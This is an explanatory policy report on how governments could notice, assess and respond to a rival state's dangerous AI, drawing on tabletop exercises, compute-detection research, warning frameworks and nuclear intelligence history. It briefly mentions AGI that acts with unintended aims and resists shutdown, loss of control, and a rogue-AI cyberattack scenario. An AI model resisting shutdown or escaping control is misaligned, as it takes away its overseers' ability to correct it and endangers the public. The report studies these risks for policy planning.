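# Can governments be relied on to respond to a rival's dangerous AI?

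## What would it take for a government to deal with a rival's dangerous AI?

Governments try to find out about dangerous foreign technology and respond before it harms them. They have done this with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for decades, with mixed results. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case, and a difficult one because private companies build the most capable systems and sell them for everyday work, and the skills that make a system useful to a programmer or a biologist also make it useful to an attacker.

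Jim Mitre, a vice president of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work on defence, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), asked what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". AI like this could end the shortage of experts in cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that this shortage has held such operations back more than anything else, and that the publicly known ones have mostly disappointed the strategists who expected them to decide conflicts.

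Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks, might pose five problems for national security. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a first cyberstrike so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. Power may also shift gradually toward the states that adopt the technology best, which need not be the ones that invented it. AI could act as a "malicious mentor", helping people without the necessary training to build a weapon. It could become an actor with aims its designers never intended, and resist shutdown. Finally, the race to develop AGI could lead to war if one side misjudges how far along the other is. Most of these problems could arrive as an emergency, but an emergency plan does little for the gradual shift in power because there is no particular day on which to respond.

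Mitre did not say where the company in his scenario was. If it is American, officials in Washington can send for its executives, ask for access to the model, and look for a law that lets them delay the release. If it is in Shenzhen, they lose most of these options. The US government can neither inspect the model nor order anyone to stop, and there may be no announcement. Mitre touched on this possibility in a video that accompanies the testimony, listing a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead" among the contingencies to plan for.

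Dealing with a dangerous AI is hard for a government even when the developer is domestic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the players' own government had funded. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks, which a foreign developer might not have given them.

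A government's rival is a foreign state, or a company under that state's jurisdiction, whose interests conflict with the government's own. For Beijing, the rivals include American companies. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm or give the system's owner a decisive strategic advantage, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale or helping to make biological weapons. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter.

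A model can be dangerous without being a frontier model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis prompted by the US company Anthropic's Mythos models, notes that less capable models have beaten stronger ones at finding and exploiting flaws when engineers built them into specialised systems. A model can also be dangerous before it reaches AGI. Speakers at a US Capitol roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), wanted to base policy on specific capabilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, because people use "AGI" to mean too many different things.

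### Use, release and loss of control

If a rival state uses a dangerous system deliberately, another government faces a known adversary that it can threaten, bargain with or retaliate against. Mitre's wonder weapon falls under this case, which existing defence institutions understand best.

A rival may instead release the system to everyone by publishing the weights. This takes no hostile intent, since the company may only want people to build on its model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, nobody can recall the model after that, its safeguards are easier to remove, and users can run it where no one is watching. In the second half of Shamir and colleagues' exercise, an open-weight competitor appeared with FlowGPT's abilities and few safety constraints, and the players' leverage over FlowGPT's developer was no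 longer much use. A deal with the rival state after publication would not get the weights back either. Meanwhile, the number of possible attackers grows. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans at offensive cyber operations and concluded, in the words of their title, that *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

The rival may instead lose control of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. A rival that loses control is also a victim, and may be the only party that knows how the system works.

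A government will struggle to choose a response if it cannot tell whether an attack came from a rival state, terrorists or a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise in which players, many of them current or former US officials, advised the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and said the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They saw no way to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. A two-hour game is weak evidence of what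 a real cabinet would do, but a real cabinet would face the same conflict between these options.

Some writers put less weight on whether a rival can control its AI. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME, argues that if China were the first to come to the brink of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans in virtually every field, the United States would face an existential threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. That may be right about the size of the danger, and until China built superintelligence, the same pressure on Beijing might work in either case. Afterwards, it would not work in both, because there is no reason to expect a threat that can deter a government to deter a program that nobody commands.

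### Able, willing, and right

Trust is an attitude that citizens, allies and companies can have or lack, for good reasons or bad ones. A government is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Judging this requires looking at how the government has done before and what it has ready now, because an opinion poll cannot settle the question.

To be relied on, a government must be both competent enough to respond and willing to do so. Panellists at the roundtable in the Capitol thought the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond well to more general and autonomous AI, and that its efforts were fragmented. In the European exercises, the state had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. Reluctance to act against a foreign rival would have other causes, such as fear of escalation, but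 it could also lead a capable government to choose not to act.

A government that chooses not to act against a rival's AI might be choosing well. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario in which US intelligence learns of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months. All the players heard the same briefing, but those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up the American one, while those who worried more about the technology itself were ready to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Because one group can see paralysis where the other sees prudence, it is hard to judge from outside whether a government is willing to act.

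A government that acts quickly and resolutely can still make matters worse, and may even start a war, if it acts on a false report. Mitre warned the senators that states' beliefs about a rival's AI could matter as much as its actual capabilities, and that a misreading could lead to pre-emptive action. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, players' views of how large an advantage the first to reach AGI would gain affected how seriously they took options that could destabilise relations with China.

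### The response chain

A response to a known threat takes four steps: notice, assess, decide, act. Together they make up the response chain.

Intelligence agencies are responsible for detecting a foreign project. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Assessing a model requires people who can test it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it for the British government.

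Political leaders decide how to respond to a rival's dangerous AI. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) urges governments to settle how they will make that decision before AI-enabled attacks arrive. Who acts depends on the threat. The main US body for civilian networks is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the networks' owners defend them. But no US office is responsible for extending the country's deterrence policy to threats specific to AI, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

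An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a rival has trained a model that can break into the control systems of power grids. The government has a 0.8 chance of noticing. If it notices, it has a 0.7 chance of judging the danger correctly. If it judges correctly, it has a 0.6 chance of deciding in time, and if it decides in time, a 0.5 chance that what it does will work. The chance of getting through all four is

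0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168,

or about 17%. No single step looked hopeless. The sum does not require the steps to be independent of one another, because each figure already takes the earlier successes as given. Perfect spying, with the other figures unchanged, would lift the result only to 21%. Raising the last step from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift it to 30%. To reach about two in three, the government would need something like 0.9 at every step.

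*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a state might have to be able to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. The team rated whether a response would fail without each one. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they had rated to be essential, so a state lacking any one of those 12 would fail. Biological scenarios had few essential capabilities. The team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings per capability, and calls the numbers illustrative. If this pattern holds, multiplying together the chances that a state has each capability describes its chance of stopping a runaway AI fairly well, but describes its chance against an AI-assisted biological attack less well.

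The main flaw in the chain is that it leaves out defences that work even when nobody has noticed a threat. Backup systems for a power grid help against an AI-enabled attack whether or not anyone knew about the model beforehand. The players in the Los Angeles scenario couldn't agree on a culprit, but they could still name measures worth taking against every suspect, such as hardening critical infrastructure and military communications. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a later *Infinite Potential* report, put 119 participants through a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Officials might well learn of the virus before they learned of the model, and vaccines and hospital beds would help just as much.

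Suppose general defences prevent the harm in 30% of the cases where the chain breaks. The chance of safety becomes 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.3, or about 42%, even if intelligence doesn't improve. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should prioritise measures that avert disaster on any path AI might take. But such defences have to work against more than the threat planners expect. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations for it failed to anticipate a virus spread by people without symptoms.

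### Lead time

A response can go through all four steps and still come too late. Lead time is the time between a government's first usable warning and the moment the rival can use the capability. If the response takes longer than that, the country is exposed for the difference:

exposure = time needed to respond − lead time, and never less than zero.

Suppose a home company reaches a dangerous capability seven months before a rival does, and its government takes this as the warning. The government needs nine months to respond: one to assess the danger, two to decide what to do and six to fix the country's defences. The country is therefore exposed for two months after the rival reaches the capability. Now suppose the rival gets there first and the government notices three months late. The lead time is minus three months and the response still takes nine, so the country is exposed for twelve.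 The government responds just as quickly in both cases, but the exposure is ten months longer in the second because the rival got there first and the government didn't notice straight away.

These figures are invented, and the real gap between American and Chinese models is disputed, but the arithmetic shows where a government can save time. In the first example, assessment and repair together take exactly the seven months available, so a government that decided in a day would cut its exposure from two months to about a day. A government that began repairs on the day of the warning, while still assessing and deciding, would finish with a month to spare, though it would sometimes spend the money on a false alarm.

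Repair may also take longer than planned. After a software flaw is found, someone has to report it, the developer has to write a fix, and the people who run the software have to install it. IAPS warns that AI could speed up the discovery of flaws so much that repairs cannot keep up.

The arithmetic makes the start and end of the lead time look more definite than they are. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A narrower capability could also emerge gradually and unnoticed. The seven months also depend on the home company telling its government the day it reaches the capability. If the company waits three months to do so, the lead time falls to four months and the exposure rises to five.

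## Can intelligence agencies see a rival's AI project coming?

A government can respond to a rival's AI project only once it notices it, and its lead time starts then. How much American, British or Chinese agencies can see of each other's AI projects is secret. However, researchers who study how states could enforce a treaty limiting AI have published relevant estimates, because they have had to work out how one state would find computing sites that another had hidden. An intelligence agency watching a rival has the same job with fewer tools, since it cannot send inspectors without a treaty.

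### Chips, buildings and power

Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Sales records from this small industry show roughly how much computing power a country has acquired. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

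Smuggling makes the records less reliable. If a trading company in a third country buys chips and passes them on, the records show the wrong owner. An agency can look for firms that buy far more chips than their business needs, but even a perfect list of owners would not show where the chips were or what they were being used for.

To find the chips themselves, analysts look for cooling equipment. Researchers measure computing power in H100s, after a chip made by the US company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of that much heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings so small. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs fade as sites shrink:

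| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling | What else looks like this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | very little of the same size |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | almost any commercial building |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW if nobody has tried to hide them. This rests on one analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier caught every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold at 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers. Finding sites also takes a lot of work. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images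 to catalogue large data centres, and those it has identified hold 15% of the world's frontier chips.

A site at the edge of visibility can still do a lot. Suppose each of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an H100 in training. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so the site could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

Four of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The site could exceed the two lower limits within three months, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site ten times as large would reach it in under ten months.

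A rival might be able to hide a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. A rival could disguise the site as an aluminium smelter. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), smelters need comparable amounts of power, and their transmission lines are visible even on public satellite images. Heavy power lines at a smelter would therefore not look suspicious, and inspectors under the proposed treaty might visit every smelter to check. A rival could also avoid the grid by running the site on its own reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, which should be enough for 100,000 H100s.

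A rival might also hide a data center on the sea floor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a rival could train on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under water, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction but a much worse chance of finding the finished site. A data center in a mine is easier to maintain, and its builder can pass off the digging as ordinary mining, but the finished site may be easier to detect than one under water. Agencies have to watch continuously to find either kind, because the best evidence may last only as long as the construction.

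Electricity records could help an agency find a rival's data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. Utilities in a rival country also have no reason to share their records, so an agency would have to steal them.

### People, papers and messages

Intelligence agencies can monitor researchers as well as buildings. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government keep lists of the most important Chinese AI organisations and researchers. If several specialists in the same narrow subject join one company, or stop travelling to conferences, this may show what the company is working on before it has anything to release. A rival can hide such moves by officially keeping researchers in their old posts while they work on the project part-time. Small teams are also easier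 to hide, and teams would shrink if AI did more of the research.

Papers and patents show what a lab knew when it wrote them, and who works with whom. A company can keep a method secret by not publishing or patenting it, and American companies have become more secretive. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in an August 2026 report that OpenAI described the design, data and training of its GPT-3 model in detail in 2020, while much of the crucial information about automated AI research now stays inside the companies. When a productive group suddenly stops publishing, an analyst may take that as a sign of a secret project, but it could equally mean that the company's lawyers have become more careful.

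Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal what a model does before its release and what its owners intend to do with it. IFP wants the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to target Chinese lab executives, research leads, regulators and computer systems through one joint organisation, and to give analysts across the agencies access to the raw intelligence. A rival can respond by keeping its best work off networks, vetting staff and planting false information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance, while security at American labs was "shockingly lax".

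Anyone can test the models a rival releases, and open-weight models are especially easy to study. The results establish a minimum for what the rival can do. If Chinese models usually trail American ones by a certain number of months, an American official can also estimate when China will reach a capability by adding that lag to the date a US company reached it. In May 2026 Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, put the lag at seven to eight months. IFP put it at around eight, and predicted in August that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026. This is probably the easiest warning for a government to get, but it fails if the rival stops releasing its best models or takes the lead.

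### What outsiders miss

Satellite images cannot show that a rival has developed a better algorithm. An essay in AI Frontiers argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data could be as useful for judging progress as chips and data centres are. It gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025.

Better algorithms also shrink the sites an agency has to find. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms also halve the computing a given capability requires each year. The power needed for that capability would then fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. A project that takes 100 MW today would take about 10 MW in two years, which is at the limit of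 what satellites can reliably find.

A developer can also split the work across several buildings. Ten buildings with 1,000 H100s each are harder to spot than one with 10,000, although chips in different buildings have to exchange data over slower links. Koopmanschap and Barten expect splitting the work to become more practical as researchers find training methods that need less communication between chips.

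Intelligence agencies may miss the most capable models because their developers use them only in-house. Rosen and Covino warn that companies typically use their most advanced models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and that testing of these models is voluntary and uneven. The US government has this problem even with American companies.

An investigation at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 suggests how much information an outsider lacks. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed employees and studied internal data on computing, training and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified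 tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that progress on Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

People outside Anthropic had good reason to doubt that AI progress was accelerating. As late as August, IFP reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains much of the difference between the views from inside and outside the company. The scores of Anthropic's internal models ruled out the possibility that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but someone who looked only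 at the public models could still argue this.

An intelligence agency reading Anthropic's own publications would still have missed part of the company's assessment. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

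METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still inferred from the public report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Readers of the public report cannot check the conclusion against the underlying data or see the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help them judge how long the acceleration might last.

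An American agency watching a Chinese lab cannot count on the lab to invite it in or publish a summary. Even if the agency stole all the lab's evidence, it might still be unsure how to interpret it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Even after eleven weeks inside a cooperative company, METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up had been closer to 1.3 or 3.

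### The observability problem

This much uncertainty matters most if a government plans to use force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. It requires each state to recognise when the other is getting close. AI Frontiers' essay argues that neither the United States nor China could do this reliably. Chips and data centres are weak evidence of how close a rival is to superintelligence. Progress may come in bursts too short for an agency to detect, interpret and report, and it may happen at several labs with many sites each. Spying on these labs could also raise tensions, because the target cannot tell whether the spy wants to monitor the project or copy it.

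Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress can be dangerous. In one of the essay's scenarios, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, US agencies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Each government also knows that the other faces the same uncertainty, so each may fear an attack based on a misreading and be tempted to strike first.

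Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, anticipated part of this. They wanted states to learn to tell destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, and they expected cyber-espionage against AI projects to be relatively easy. They also thought AI-assisted verification could help in the far future, once development was less centralised or needed less computing power. The essay replies that these verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

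Evidence on data centres suggests that a bid for dominance will be hard to hide if it needs far more than 100,000 H100 chips, and that a government could notice it early enough to threaten the rival or bargain with it. IFP wants intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, by combining satellite and infrared images, intercepts, human sources and chip supply records. The comparison works well for chips, because they are scarce physical objects, but badly for algorithms.

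Deterrence can also work without certain detection, because it depends on whether the rival expects to be caught. Suppose an agency watches for four independent signs, each with a 30% chance of exposing a secret project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which might deter a cautious government. But if each sign also has a 10% chance of appearing when there is no such project, an agency that reacts to any single sign would then have a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, chance of raising a false alarm.

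A government can probably tell that a rival is building on a huge scale. But a decision to sabotage a particular lab would depend on knowing that the lab was weeks away from a breakthrough, which would be much harder to detect.

### Turning signs into a warning

A standard way for intelligence agencies to handle many weak signs is an indicators and warning framework. Officials agree in advance on a list of observable signs, tie each to a level of alarm, and ideally decide what they will do at each level. For example, they might agree that if a rival's leading lab triples its chip purchases and a human source reports a new model that finds software flaws, the alarm goes from low to medium and CISA asks power companies to fix their software flaws faster. Officials then don't have to argue during a crisis about what the signs mean, and they can't easily explain away a sign they put on the list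 themselves.

Rosen and Covino proposed such a framework for AI in their May 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). ODNI would develop it with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates US cyber policy. Its indicators would show when frontier capabilities were approaching levels that raise national security concerns. The agencies would work with the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, to tie the indicators to responses such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated cyber defence. Rosen and Covino also recommend that ODNI set up a team dedicated to tracking rivals' computing sites, models, research, movements of skilled staff and strategic doctrine. They leave the agencies to choose the signs and thresholds. This is the hard part, because a threshold set too low would produce constant alarms.

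A calculation with invented figures shows how misleading an alarm can be. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a dangerous capability. If it is, the framework raises the alarm 80% of the time. If it isn't, the framework raises it anyway 10% of the time. In 1,000 such years, the rival would be close in 50, and the alarm would go off in 40 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

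40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability sixfold, and a year without an alarm lowers it to about 1%. But seven in ten alarms would be false. Catching every real case would raise the probability after an alarm only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 68%. A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates would raise it to 77%. If both alarms came from the same shipment of chips, the second would add almost nothing.

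The answer also depends on what people believed beforehand. An official who initially put the probability at 20% instead of 5% would put it at 67% after the same alarm. Two officials with these different starting estimates could agree on every fact about the alarm and still disagree about whether to act.

A 30% chance is enough to justify some responses. Repairing software and collecting more intelligence are worth doing even if the alarm turns out to be false, and privately questioning the rival's government may be too. Sabotage, however, would mean attacking a project that was probably harmless. This is a reason to tie early alarms to modest, reversible measures, as the IAPS memo mostly does.

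Real false-alarm rates may not be low. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress, and notes that several scientists who built the atomic bomb later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet work. A government that overestimates its rival may speed up its own projects and take less care with them, even if it never considers an attack.

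### Public warnings, and AI as an analyst

The US intelligence agencies publish an assessment of worldwide threats every year, and the March 2026 edition gives AI far more prominence than the previous two did. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the new edition calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. The agencies believe China is driving large-scale adoption of AI at home and abroad with its large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. The 2025 edition described a Chinese national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

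These judgements are about broad national strength and are useful for planning a budget. None of the passages Defense One quotes gives a date by which a Chinese lab might reach a particular dangerous capability, or a sign that would show it had. The agencies may say more in classified reports, where such warnings would normally go. The public version gives a company or local government little help in deciding when to act.

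*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examined whether AI could help intelligence agencies give better warnings. It found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises such as wars and coups. The study was done for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It drew on a review of existing tools and on interviews with officials, academics and people in industry, mostly in late 2024. Some models scored a country's risk of instability years ahead, but the results tended to be things analysts already knew, such as that Niger was less stable than Denmark. Models that predicted where an event would happen worked only days or weeks ahead.

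AI looked more promising for tracking signs of risk across far more data than human analysts can read, and for quickly working out what might follow a sudden shock, especially in places that agencies usually neglect. Both uses would suit a framework for watching AI projects, where an analyst has to compare chip sales, satellite images, job advertisements and technical papers in several languages. AI systems have improved a great deal since the interviews, so the study probably understates what they can now do with such material.

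The study identified two obstacles that better models would not remove. First, leaders' decisions can be impulsive or deliberately deceptive, and are hard to predict even with good secret intelligence. Second, there is too little data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from many ordinary storms, but most of the conflict datasets the study examined held a few dozen cases, and the team wanted tens of thousands. The study's three-stage plan therefore starts with collecting and standardising data, then gives analysts a set of separate models to compare, and finally combines everything into one large simulation. A system to warn of a rival's dangerous AI would have even less data to learn from than one that predicts coups, because there are so few past cases.

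## How often has official warning of foreign weapons and technology failed?

Intelligence agencies have hardly any record on AI, but they have estimated foreign countries' progress toward nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and researchers can now compare many of those estimates with what happened. The best-known cases are mostly failures, because a failure leads to an inquiry and a correct estimate usually doesn't. A wrong estimate may also have been reasonable. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that a general who expects to win a battle and loses it may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The usual solution is to check many judgements together. If generals win about 70% of the battles they gave themselves a 70% chance of winning, their confidence is about right.

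### How often the estimates were right

Miller (2021) checked US analysts' assessments from 1957 to 1966 of which countries meant to acquire nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated period, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it didn't. Of 199 testable assessments, 78% were correct. Another 54 were too vague to test because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", according to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. About 62% of all 253 assessments were therefore both testable and correct.

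The results improved sharply around 1960. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts got 21 of 43 assessments right, about the same as chance, and 18 of their 22 mistakes were false alarms. From 1960 to 1966 they got 135 of 156 right, or 87%, well above the 64% they would have scored by answering "no" to every question. Miller concludes that they had learned from their early failures. New spy satellites are a less likely explanation, because they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. The analysts were still overconfident. Over the whole decade, 3 of the 36 things they had ruled out happened, and 10 of the 45 they had treated as certain did not.

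Other counts differ on which mistake is more common. Montgomery and Mount (2006), in *Misunderestimation*, studied 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated these programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. Alex Bollfrass, who spent several years comparing American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, found almost the opposite. He reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that well over 90% of US and British estimates were correct, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also found that agencies in continental Europe were wrong half the time.

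Much of this disagreement probably comes from which cases each study counted. A study of only the states that tried to build a bomb leaves out the many countries for which "no" was an easy correct answer. A count that starts in the 1960s leaves out most of the false alarms that Miller found. Because the results depend on which cases are counted, 90% is not the chance that an agency will judge the next difficult case correctly. Bollfrass found that estimates got worse as programmes became larger and more complex, and that collecting more information about the large programmes did not seem to compensate.

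Intelligence agencies were much better at describing equipment than at working out what a government meant to do with it. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. Analysts usually described the two countries' existing capabilities accurately, but more raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably improve their understanding of them.

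Intelligence assessments could also miss a whole plant. Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978 and announced it in November 1983, and none of the assessments Bollfrass found from before the announcement mentioned it. US intelligence may have come close to finding it. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything before he arrived.

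### The Soviet bomb, 1949

At the end of the Second World War, Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would take 20 years to get an atomic bomb, and President Harry Truman thought it would "never" have one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The intelligence agencies came closer. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was "remotely possible". The agencies repeated the 1953 date in July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August.

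The test came almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest one. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes several causes. Soviet security was extremely tight. Soviet spies had saved their country a year or two by stealing American secrets, and US analysts did not yet know how much they had taken. The CIA also had good evidence that it failed to use. Its agents had learned in detail about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the analysts in its Office of Research and Estimates were preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general.

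*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) adds that this office had cut itself off from almost the entire foreign policy and defence establishment. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarises a related argument by the historian Vince Houghton. Houghton thinks the United States judged the German bomb project well during the war because Groves controlled all the intelligence work on it, and that nobody had the same control over intelligence work on the Soviet Union.

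By 20 September, other parts of the government had proof of the test. On 3 September a US weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive particles on its filters. This was the 112th alert from a detection system that had been in routine use only since that spring, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. The Air Force sent more planes, Britain flew its own, the Navy tested rainwater, and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed a sample independently. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which surprised the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the Americans could detect one. The system could tolerate 111 false alarms because the first response to an alert was only to collect more evidence.

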